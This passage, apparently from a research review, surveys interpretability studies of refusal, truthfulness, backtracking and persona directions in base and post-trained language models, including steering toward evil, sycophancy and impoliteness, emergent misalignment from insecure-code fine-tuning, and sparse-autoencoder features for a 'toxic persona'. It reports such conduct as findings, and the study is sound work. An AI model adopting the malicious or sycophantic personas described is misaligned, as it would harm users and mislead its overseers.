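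Steering has a different weakness, because distinct directions can produce the same effect. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, such as refusing because a request is unsafe, lacks information or is beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. But steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in almost the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. So a base-model direction and a chat-model direction may be different even if both make a model refuse.

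### Refusal

Refusal is a natural test case because developers train chat models to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found one direction in each that controls whether it refuses. They computed each direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. In an appendix, they report that the chat models' directions are similarly expressed in the activations of four base models.

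This result shows that the direction is readable in base models, but not that those models have any tendency to refuse. The direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and telling these apart helps a model predict text, since different text tends to follow them.

Base models do sometimes refuse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful instructions, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Adding a refusal direction, from either the base or the chat model, raised the base models' refusal rate above 88%. For Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the team concludes from further interventions that the base model already uses the same refusal representation as the chat model, and that chat training strengthens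 it.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the base model to its post-trained versions, and mostly found it weak. They added refusal directions while the models answered harmless prompts and counted the answers that opened with a refusal phrase:

| Post-trained model | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
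|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base direction raised the Llama base model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, but it hardly affects the Instruct model.

The 85% in the first row is an exception. Du and colleagues suggest that the supervised model is easily made to refuse, and that preference optimisation later reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. But the supervised model comes from the Tülu 3 project and the Instruct model from Meta. They share only their base model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation from other differences in training.

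Some of the weak transfer may also come from the method. The team chose the best layer and token for each model separately, and for Llama they read the base model at the fourth token from the end and the Instruct model at the last. The prompt formats differed too. These differences could help explain why the Llama directions had very low cosine similarity. They can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen and Gemma the layer and token position were the same for both models and transfer was still poor. The team also added each direction at its original length, so a short base direction would have steered less.

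In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which appear in both studies, the chat direction works in the base model, but the base direction works badly in the chat model. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that refusal depends on the first of two numbers in the stream, and the second represents how violent the wording is. The chat model's direction is (1, 0). In the base model, harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 3). They therefore differ by 1 along the chat direction, so it can be used to tell them apart, and adding it changes only the number that refusal depends on. The base direction, scaled to length one, is (0.32, 0.95). Adding it to the chat model has about a third of the chat direction's effect on refusal and mostly changes the number for violent wording.

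Refusal can therefore be read from base models, and refusal directions can steer these models. How well a base model's direction transfers depends heavily on the fine-tuned model. For example, the direction from base Llama-3.1-8B would have worked poorly for controlling the Instruct model.

### Truthfulness

In the same paper, Du and colleagues found much better transfer for truthfulness. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. The statements were simple claims about things like which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They used five datasets to compute the direction and tested it on a sixth.

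Used as a probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's direction classified statements about as well as the Instruct model's own direction. Across the six datasets, it did between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better.

For steering, the models judged whether a statement was true or false after seeing four worked examples. The team measured how far the intervention moved *P*, the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible move. For a false statement this is

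effect = (*P*_after − *P*_before) / (1 − *P*_before).

If *P* starts at −0.8 and steering raises it to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8 = 0.8. The base direction's effects on the Instruct model ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across datasets, always within 0.04 of the effects of the Instruct model's own direction. In one example, the base direction made the Instruct model label as true, with a probability of 0.94, the statement that Paris is in China. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

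The truthfulness direction can therefore be read from the base model, steers it, and transfers to the post-trained model. The evidence that the base model uses this direction is less direct. The team copied activations from a true statement into the model's run on a false one, and found the positions and layers where this pushed the answer towards "TRUE". This is closer to a test of use than adding an artificial vector, because the model really produces the copied activations. But it replaces the whole activation at that position, including everything outside the truthfulness direction. The experiments also don't test whether post-training changed the models' truthfulness through this direction.

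One plausible reason truthfulness differs from refusal is that knowing whether a statement is true helps to predict many kinds of text, whereas refusing is mostly something assistants do. The tests also favour truthfulness, because the truthfulness test gave both models the same plain statements and examples, without a separate chat format for each. A trait such as malice shares something with both cases, because it describes characters in ordinary text but researchers measure it in an assistant's answers.

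### Backtracking

Reasoning models write out many steps before giving an answer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines backtracking as abandoning the current approach to try another, and finds that reasoning models do it more than ordinary ones. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for the origins of backtracking in the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning.

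The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. The team then ran both models on these solutions. For each model, they averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the average over the whole set. They chose these earlier tokens to try to capture what leads to backtracking, and this gave better steering than using the backtracking sentence itself.

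The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, but some of that similarity could be because both models had processed the same text.

So a direction can transfer to a later model without having the same effect in the earlier one. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant and that fine-tuning repurposed it as an input to backtracking. In the made-up model above, the base model would compute *h*₁, but no later layer would use it to produce the behaviour until fine-tuning added the connection.

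The direction is a poor detector of backtracking, however. It is active throughout ordinary reasoning, including in places where no backtrack follows, and the team also found backtracks where it was absent. They suspect it is one of several inputs to backtracking and present their result as an existence proof from a single pair of models.

The measurement is also fairly crude because it counts how often the model writes "wait" or "hmm". In a manual check, about 83% of the flagged sentences were real backtracks. But GPT-4o's labels matched the keyword count on 63% of flagged sentences without steering and only 48% at the strongest steering tested, so some of the extra "waits" may not mark real backtracking. The base model's direction doesn't directly make the word "wait" more likely in the output, which rules out the simplest explanation of the effect.

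Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, followed this up with nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair they trained between 5 and 15 vectors, one for each type of reasoning step, to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. The base model then attempted maths problems while the reasoning model's activations determined when to add each vector. On one set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% alone and 95.5% with this steering, while its reasoning version scored 97.2%. Steering closed about 94% of the gap between the two models.

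Across three benchmarks, the method closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but only 11% for models trained on another model's reasoning. It closed essentially none of the gap for the pair that Ward's team had studied. The results of the two papers are consistent if, in that pair, supervised training built new mechanisms that take a direction already in the base model as one of their inputs. Steering the base model would then fail to reproduce the behaviour because the base model lacks those mechanisms.

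The high figure for models trained with reinforcement learning suggests that their base models could already carry out the reasoning steps and mainly learned when to use them. But Venhoff and colleagues found the vectors by optimising them against the reasoning model's output. This could find a vector that produces a useful step in the base model even if the base model's activations never move in that direction without intervention. They also acknowledge that the figure for the other models could be low because the search failed.

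### How large a cosine has to be

People often argue that a direction was already present because a direction from an earlier model resembles one from a later model more than chance would predict. The strength of this argument depends on how chance is defined. The simplest null hypothesis treats the two directions as random vectors.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026). Take two random vectors *u* and *w* of this width, both of length one. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the angle between them, so choose coordinates in which *w* is (1, 0, 0, …). The cosine is then simply *u*₁, the first entry of *u*. The squares of all 4,096 entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/4,096. Since *u*₁ itself averages zero, its standard deviation is

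√(1/4,096) = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report a cosine of roughly 0.3 between the earliest persona vectors they could extract from a model in pretraining and the vectors at the end of pretraining. That is about 19 standard deviations above zero (0.3 × 64), so two unrelated random vectors would practically never be so similar.

But 0.3 is also a weak resemblance. If *u* and *w* have a cosine of 0.3, then

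*u* = 0.3*w* + 0.954*p*,

where *p* is a vector of length one perpendicular to *w*. The squared lengths of the two parts are 0.09 and 0.91, so only 9% of *u*'s squared length lies along *w*. The angle between them is about 73 degrees. Even Ward's cosine of 0.74 leaves 45% of the squared length outside the shared direction.

Random vectors are also too easy a comparison, because real activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Suppose that trait vectors are about as concentrated as Lu's role vectors, with ten directions sharing 70% of the variance equally and the other 4,086 sharing the rest. For two vectors drawn independently from this distribution, the variance of the cosine is approximately the sum of the squared shares:

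10 × 0.07² + 4,086 × (0.3/4,086)² ≈ 0.049.

The standard deviation is then roughly 0.2, so a cosine of 0.3 is only about one and a half standard deviations from zero, and unrelated traits would often reach it. The shares here are invented, and the true distribution may be more or less concentrated, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on the null hypothesis.

A better benchmark is the similarity between directions for related but different traits. Joad's directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, so 0.3 is not impressive by that standard. The comparison is only approximate, because Joad's directions came from a single finished model, while the persona vectors came from different points in training. A direct test would compare an early vector for evil with the final vectors for evil, rudeness and several other traits, and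 check whether it is most similar to the final one for evil.

The same issue arises in steering and probing experiments:

- Venhoff and colleagues tested two controls on two pairs of models where the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Random vectors made the base model worse, for a score of −28% in one pair and −13% in the other. Real vectors for the wrong type of reasoning step still closed 20% to 28%. The method's advantage is at least 90 points over random vectors but only about 50 to 57 over the wrong real ones.
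- Ward and colleagues compared their direction with vectors for other reasoning steps, such as deduction and setting up the problem, and it had a clearly larger effect. They also found that random noise made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, so some of this behaviour needs no particular direction.
- Cao and colleagues trained a second probe to detect whether a request was unusually long, a property that has nothing to do with harm. At the end of the chat template, its separation also fell, to 58% in the models that refused less and 72% in the others. Some of the drop in the harmfulness probe therefore reflects a general change at that token.

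### Before what?

The word "before" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a direction was present before a particular fine-tune, that it was present before any post-training, or that the model learned it in pretraining.

The easiest claim to establish is that a direction was present before a particular fine-tune. Researchers need only the model that the harmful fine-tuning started from, which is usually instruction-tuned. This is enough for a developer who wants to check a dataset before training on it, whether the direction came from pretraining or an earlier stage of post-training.

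Showing that a direction existed before post-training requires testing the base model. This matters for explaining emergent misalignment, because safety training might itself create a direction that separates good assistant behaviour from bad, and harmful fine-tuning could then move the model toward the bad end. That direction would have been present before the harmful fine-tuning, but it would not support the idea that models learn about malicious characters from ordinary text.

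To show that a model learned a direction in pretraining, researchers need to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Finding the direction in the finished base model isn't quite enough, because even an untrained network passes along some information about which words a text contains. A probe might therefore separate malicious from harmless text by vocabulary alone. Researchers should show that the direction becomes easier to read, or better at steering, as training continues. Persona vectors from early checkpoints steer the finished model, so they are better evidence of learning in pretraining than a direction found in a single checkpoint.

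A direction learned in pretraining may still have come from assistants, because the web text used to train recent base models can include ChatGPT transcripts, and a model could learn to refuse from them. Kissane and colleagues therefore examined LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. The direction extracted from it often produced a different kind of refusal, in which the model responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. The team takes this as a sign that chat training changed the refusal mechanism more in this model than in Gemma or Qwen.

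Leaked transcripts would explain the difference, but so might LLaMA 1's weaker general ability, and the team tested only one model of that age. A commenter on the post also questioned whether the newer base models were pure base models, since their developers might have added safety training before release. The team accepted this limitation. In a further check in the discussion, Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset, the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. Some refusal therefore seems to arise without hidden safety training, though much less than in the newer models.

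## Persona directions in base models and when they form

Researchers can find when a model acquires a persona direction by repeating the extraction at successive training checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 17 checkpoints from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, nine of them in the first 100 billion. At each checkpoint they tried to extract vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

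### The first usable vectors

The team first used each vector to steer the checkpoint it came from. The model continued 20 neutral situations about Alex, ten times each, and a judge scored every continuation for the trait from 0 to 100. The steering effect is

Δ = (average score with steering) − (average score without steering).

Extraction of persona vectors first succeeded at 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Steering with these vectors raised trait scores by 9.7 points for evil, 12.1 for sycophancy and 16.9 for impoliteness. At 21 billion tokens the model's text was still clumsy, but steering clearly changed its content. Given the opening "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business", the unsteered model wrote about Alex producing things that nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

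From 29 billion tokens onwards, the effect for evil stayed between about 10 and 20 points, with no clear upward trend. The effect for impoliteness grew to 38 points by the end of pretraining. The effect for sycophancy fluctuated between about 7 and 42 points, and four of the seven vectors from before 100 billion tokens had no statistically significant effect. Some of this movement is probably noise, because there were only 20 test situations.

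The humour vectors had only a weak effect. The first, from 21 billion tokens into pretraining, raised the humour score by an insignificant 1.2 points, and the one from the end of pretraining raised it by 5.3. The team suggests that being funny takes language skills that the base model was still acquiring. But they also steered humour with a smaller coefficient, 0.3 instead of 0.5, to keep the text coherent, and this probably reduced the effect.

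These are the latest possible onset times. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's answers were incoherent for every trait. At 8.4 billion, it could write coherent text from the evil descriptions, but the text wasn't evil enough to pass the filter. A checkpoint might already distinguish malicious characters from kind ones in its input and still fail this test because it can't yet write as a malicious character.

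Researchers could look for earlier directions by running an early checkpoint on fluent text from a later one. This would show only that the direction can be read from the early checkpoint's activations, since a steering test also requires coherent output. Once a checkpoint could write in character at all, its success rate had little effect on how strongly its vectors steered, and vectors from checkpoints with few successes sometimes steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

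### Early vectors in the finished model

The second test was whether vectors from pretraining also steer Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the model that has been through all of post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that they do, and that post-training inherits the directions instead of building them. The size of the effects, which they list in an appendix, makes this conclusion much weaker for the earliest vectors:

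| Trait | Earliest vector, in its own checkpoint | Earliest vector, in Instruct | Final base vector, in Instruct | Instruct's own vector, in Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +9.7 | +0.1 | +11.3 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | +12.1 | +4.7 | +7.1 | +20.1 |
| Impolite | +16.9 | +0.8 | +9.6 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +8.6 |

The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect on Instruct, but it is less than a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. Sycophancy is the only trait for which the earliest vector has much of the final base vector's effect. No impoliteness vector from before about 3 trillion tokens, roughly halfway through pretraining, has a significant effect.

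Some of this weakness comes from the finished model rather than the vectors, since the model after supervised fine-tuning alone is easier to push towards evil. In that supervised model, the evil vector from 29 billion tokens raises the score by 11.9 points, about half the 24.0-point rise from the final base vector. So by roughly 0.5% of pretraining, Olmo 3 had an evil direction that carried over to the supervised model. The 0.22% figure applies to steering the same checkpoint the vector came from. For evil, it greatly understates how long a direction took to become useful in the finished assistant.

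### Suppression during preference optimisation

The team also extracted vectors from each post-trained version of Olmo 3 and used them to steer that same version. The evil effect fell from 32.3 points after supervised fine-tuning to 17.2 after preference optimisation, and the sycophancy effect fell from 41.5 to 26.1. Reinforcement learning then changed the evil effect only slightly and reduced the sycophancy effect to 20.1. The effect of the final base vector also fell at preference optimisation, from 24.0 to 12.6 for evil but only from 9.8 to 7.7 for sycophancy.

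Suppression here means that steering moves the score less, not that the model shows the trait less without steering. As described in the section on training stages, the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled during preference optimisation. The two measurements use different questions, but together they suggest that a model can become harder to steer towards sycophancy while becoming more sycophantic by default.

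The results for impoliteness were different. A vector extracted from the supervised model raised that model's impoliteness score by only 2.5 points, which the team attributes to the polite style of the training examples. The final base vector raised the same score by 20.0 points. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the supervised model kept a usable impoliteness direction that the extraction failed to recover.

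### How the directions change

The cosine similarity between a checkpoint's vector and the final one rises steadily from about 0.3, while the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints stays high throughout. These findings are compatible because small changes add up. Evil has 15 vectors and therefore 14 steps between them. If every step had a cosine of 0.92 and turned the vector in a new direction, the first and last vectors would have a cosine of about

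0.92¹⁴ ≈ 0.31.

A direction can therefore persist from each checkpoint to the next and still end up far from where it began. In the team's two-dimensional map of all the vectors, the four traits were distinct from the start. The vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel, and only those for sycophancy stayed close to their starting point. That may be why the earliest sycophancy vector transfers best to Instruct.

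The kind of evil in the model's continuations also changed during training. The team had a language model sort the evil continuations by motive, using a scheme from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. Harm as a means to an end was common throughout, while harm for pleasure became more frequent early in training. In the sycophantic continuations, avoiding a problem instead of naming it became less common. People checked only a small sample of the evil labels, including six cases of harm for pleasure, so the trends are tentative.

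The measured effect also depends on prompt format. For evil, the team computed separate vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and a fourth from all three together. Averaged over three test formats, these vectors raised evil scores by 12.8, 9.9, 12.2 and 12.4 points respectively. The test format mattered more, since all four vectors raised scores by 19 to 26 points in dialogues but only 4 to 8 in stories. The checkpoint figures come from character descriptions alone, and other formats might have given a different onset. Descriptions were at least the most practical choice, because 72% of the pairs of continuations they produced passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues.

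### Results from other models

The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model. Its first public checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, which is too late to confirm the earlier onset seen in Olmo 3. At that checkpoint the evil and impoliteness vectors already worked, and the sycophancy vector's effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

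How well the vectors transferred to the instruction-tuned version of Apertus depended on the trait. For sycophancy and impoliteness, most vectors from checkpoints past 3 trillion tokens raised scores by more than 20 points. For evil, the team describes vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens as almost ineffective, and even the vector from the end of pretraining, at 15 trillion, raised the score by only 4.5 points. A few early evil vectors raised it by up to 9.2 points, but the team applied those at twice the strength. Evil, the trait closest to emergent misalignment, therefore transferred worst in Apertus, although in Olmo 3 the final evil vector transferred better than the other three.

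She, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much later onset for emotions in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*. They extracted directions for six emotions from checkpoints of the model CrystalCoder. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later still, and only weakly. The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before steering worked.

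Differences in method could explain much of the gap. She et al. used the first principal component of activation differences at the last token of a prompt, while Moskvoretskii et al. averaged over whole answers that a judge had checked. She et al. also multiplied their vectors by 40 at every checkpoint, without adjusting for the magnitude of the activations. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogues before testing it, so their results don't describe pure base models.

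A successful extraction is stronger evidence than a failed one, because the method may miss a direction that exists. The early onset in Olmo 3 is therefore hard to dismiss for the traits the team tested. But it does not show when persona directions form in general, since even anger and sadness emerged at different times in the same model.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied whole characters instead of single traits. The leading component of variation among their 275 roles runs from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones. The roles were arranged along it in nearly the same way in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lay almost at the assistant-like end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role, but well inside the range on the next nine components. Characters in these models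 therefore differ most in roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

Steering the instruction-tuned models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for example, claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to play a harmful character when prompted to.

Roles at a similar distance from the assistant can differ in malice. Lu and colleagues found that angels and demons are about equally far along the axis, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across all roles, position on the axis correlated with harmful answers to a later question at between 0.39 and 0.52. Moving away from the assistant seems to make it easier for the model to adopt harmful characters without determining which character it adopts.

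All of this evidence comes from instruction-tuned models, so post-training might have created the axis. The team tested this in two ways. First, when the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma processed the same role-play, their principal components were nearly identical. The shared text may explain some of that similarity, but the result still suggests that the base model distinguishes the same characters when it reads them.

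Second, they took the Assistant Axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. A base model has no default assistant to strengthen, so they had it complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They sampled 400 completions of each opening at every steering strength and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into categories.

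Steering both base models towards the assistant end made their outputs describe supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a spiritual or religious purpose less often. Their self-descriptions also presented a friendlier, kinder character. Other changes depended on the model, with fewer mentions of being outgoing or anxious in Gemma's outputs and fewer mentions of being creative or curious in Llama's.

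Lu's team concludes that the axis comes mostly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that the idea of being an AI becomes associated with it in post-training. The steering results support this, but the team took the direction from a later model and applied it to an earlier one. The results therefore show that the base models respond sensibly to that direction, but not that they use it to organise characters on their own. The Gemma components are evidence that Gemma's base model does use it this way, but for Llama the team had only the steering result.

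### Making a base model act as an assistant with trained vectors

The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes an experiment that tried to produce a whole assistant by steering. The author froze Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, and added one vector at each of its 36 layers, or three per layer in some runs. The vectors had about 92,000 or 276,000 trainable parameters in total.

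The author found the vectors by gradient descent. As in supervised fine-tuning, training lowered the model's prediction loss on example conversations (usually 1,250 to 20,000), but it changed only the added vectors. The loss also covered the user's messages, which supervised fine-tuning typically leaves out.

With the best vectors, the base model answered questions, followed instructions and called itself an AI assistant. On 25 tasks graded by Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored close to the official instruction-tuned version. Its main weakness was that it failed to end its turn and went on to write the user's next message. With one set of vectors, this usually happened after six to eight exchanges. Two of the 11 training runs produced only gibberish. Tripling the strength of the vectors tended to make the model answer in Spanish. The author warns that the grades didn't entirely match their impression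 of which vectors worked best.

The experiment is good evidence that a small, fixed push can make this base model behave like an assistant, but weaker evidence that an assistant direction was already there. Successful steering is an independent test of an extracted vector, because the vector was not adjusted to make steering work. Gradient descent, by contrast, finds whatever vectors produce the desired output.

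Like Venhoff's optimised vectors, the trained vectors may therefore push activations to values they would never take on ordinary text. The vectors can also store some information from the example conversations about how assistants behave. Training a constant vector at each layer is in effect a very restricted form of fine-tuning.

The vectors contain so few numbers that they can hardly have taught the model the grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning in its answers. A useful control would be to train equally small vectors on a made-up style of conversation that appears on no web page. If that worked just as well, the original result would show how flexible the method is, rather than what the base model knew about assistants.

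The author also found that the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models' activations was much larger than the trained vectors, which suggests that ordinary post-training reaches similar behaviour by other means.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a theory that would connect these findings. The three Anthropic researchers propose that a language model resembles an author who can write many characters, and that the assistant people talk to is one of them. They call this character the Assistant. They don't claim the basic idea as their own, since several earlier writers had proposed versions of it. The formal statement of *the persona selection model* has four premises:

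1. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas. This includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates the distribution. Each training example counts as evidence, so personas that would have given the example answer gain weight and the others lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution. Chance and the content of a conversation continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
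4. The Assistant's traits are a key influence on how the finished AI system behaves.

The second premise has the form of Bayes' rule. For a training prompt *x* and answer *y*,

P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(persona) × P(*y* | *x*, persona).

Suppose the model starts with 90% of the weight on a careful programmer, 8% on a careless one and 2% on a malicious one, and that they would write a given piece of insecure code with probabilities 0.01, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. After one such example, multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.009, 0.02 and 0.01, so the malicious programmer's share rises from 2% to 26%. After two examples it is about 50%, and after five about 89%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three would be likely to write it and the shares would hardly change. This is how the theory explains the harmless educational control in Betley's experiment.

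The example also exposes a weakness, which a reader raised in the comments on *the persona selection model*. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained rather than malicious. If the careless programmer were as likely as the malicious one to write the code, the ratio of careless to malicious would stay at four to one, and the malicious share could never exceed 20%. The reader argued that the theory could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as easily, and asked for predictions made in advance.

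Defenders of the theory replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, because the answers insert vulnerabilities for no apparent reason. The reader disagreed, noting that many real developers loosen file permissions out of laziness. The argument is hard to settle without measuring the probabilities that the model itself assigns. Both sides found another experiment harder to dismiss, in which training a model to use outdated names for birds made it answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

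Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything the system does. They accept that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling software tools, and that the model sometimes falls out of character or portrays the Assistant badly. These concessions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute a failed prediction to an imperfect portrayal.

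### Testing the four premises

The checkpoint study mainly tests the first premise and supports it. A base model without assistant training can write evil or sycophantic characters, and directions extracted from its own text steer it. Lu's Gemma components extend this to how a base model distinguishes whole characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that probes detect emotion as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, although this shows only that the information is readable.

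None of these results shows that a base model contains hypotheses about the Assistant in particular. Moskvoretskii's vectors represent single traits, while a persona is a coherent combination of traits. Lu's steering experiment comes closest, but it brought out helpful humans, not an AI system. Marks and colleagues also warn of a selection effect. Directions learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones created by post-training, so the published evidence could overstate how much post-training reuses existing directions.

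The evidence for the second premise, which concerns what training changes, is less direct. The weaker response to evil vectors after preference optimisation could mean that training lowered the weight of evil personas, but it would fit equally well if training had added a separate mechanism that blocks harmful output. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares how personas affect base and instruction-tuned models. Training strengthened some effects and weakened others, but most kept their direction. That looks more like adjusting existing personas than replacing them, though it doesn't show that the adjustment follows Bayes' rule.

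In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers tried to instil values in a persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training. This would be expected if pretraining forms a persona and post-training brings it out. It also means that tests of a base model's behaviour can miss much of what pretraining contributed.

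Lu's team has evidence for the third premise, that context affects the character. In long conversations, the models it tested stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the topic was coding, but drifted away when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted much of a model's position on the axis. However, any theory of language models would predict some dependence on context.

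The best evidence for the fourth premise is again an intervention. When Lu's team kept activations from moving too far from the assistant end, harmful answers to role-play prompts fell by nearly 60% with little loss of ability. How close activations are to the assistant end therefore affects behaviour. It is less clear whether the Assistant is only a character, and a test with coin flips suggests that post-training changes more than what the Assistant says.

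In this test, a user describes a harmless task and a harmful one and says that a coin flip will decide between them. The message breaks off just before the result. The next word is still part of the user's message, so a neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability whatever the tasks are. Marks and colleagues found that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so, while the post-trained version gave a higher probability to the result that led to the harmless task.

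Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on three families of open models, with 400 prompts that balanced the order of the tasks and the side of the coin. The measure is

bias = P(harmless result) − P(harmful result),

which is zero for a fair coin. Nearly all the base models were close to zero. After instruction tuning, the bias was 0.66 in Qwen 2.5 14B, which means that the model gave the harmless result a probability of 83%. In Llama 3.1 8B it was only 0.08. Within a model, the bias tended to be larger for tasks that the assistant more strongly preferred to avoid when asked directly.

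In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias appeared during preference optimisation. It never appeared in a related model, Olmo 3 32B Think, whose preference data was ranked by quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct. So the kind of preference data seems to matter more than the training method. Fine-tuning on bad advice also reduced or reversed the bias, even though the user requests in that data were ordinary.

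These results fit the first premise, since the base models show almost no preference. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that the Assistant is a character whom the model plays only on its own turns. Nguyen suggests that the Assistant may still be a character, but one whose preferences affect how the model predicts other speakers, or that post-training may have given preferences to the predictor as a whole. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives another reason to treat the Assistant as special, because it finds that post-trained models can detect when they are generating text themselves, while base models can't. Nguyen proposes repeating the coin-flip test on models that developers have trained to play other characters, to see whether the bias changes with the character.

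## Misaligned-persona features found with sparse autoencoders

Base models represent cruel and kind characters before anyone trains them as assistants. Wang and colleagues used their dictionary of 2.1 million features to study which representations in GPT-4o change when it is fine-tuned on harmful data. They ranked the features by how much their activation rose in nine misaligned models, eight fine-tuned on different datasets of obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Of the top 1,000 features, ten stood out in steering tests. Adding any one of these made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

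### The ten features

A feature's number is its rank among the 1,000, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase. The team repeated the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning datasets to imitate an auditor who has no questions that bring out the misbehaviour.

| Feature | The team's label | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
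| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | 795 |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | 573 |
| #249 | Understatement | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing review | 316 |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

An auditor who read the top 100 features would therefore come across the first four, but would still need some test of misbehaviour to find out which of the 100 matter.

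Six of the ten features relate to sarcasm. Feature #89, for example, activates on long passages of deliberately bad advice, such as a mock yoga lesson that tells readers to push through unbearable pain. Training on wrong advice strengthens this feature, perhaps because confident, terrible advice on the web is often satire.

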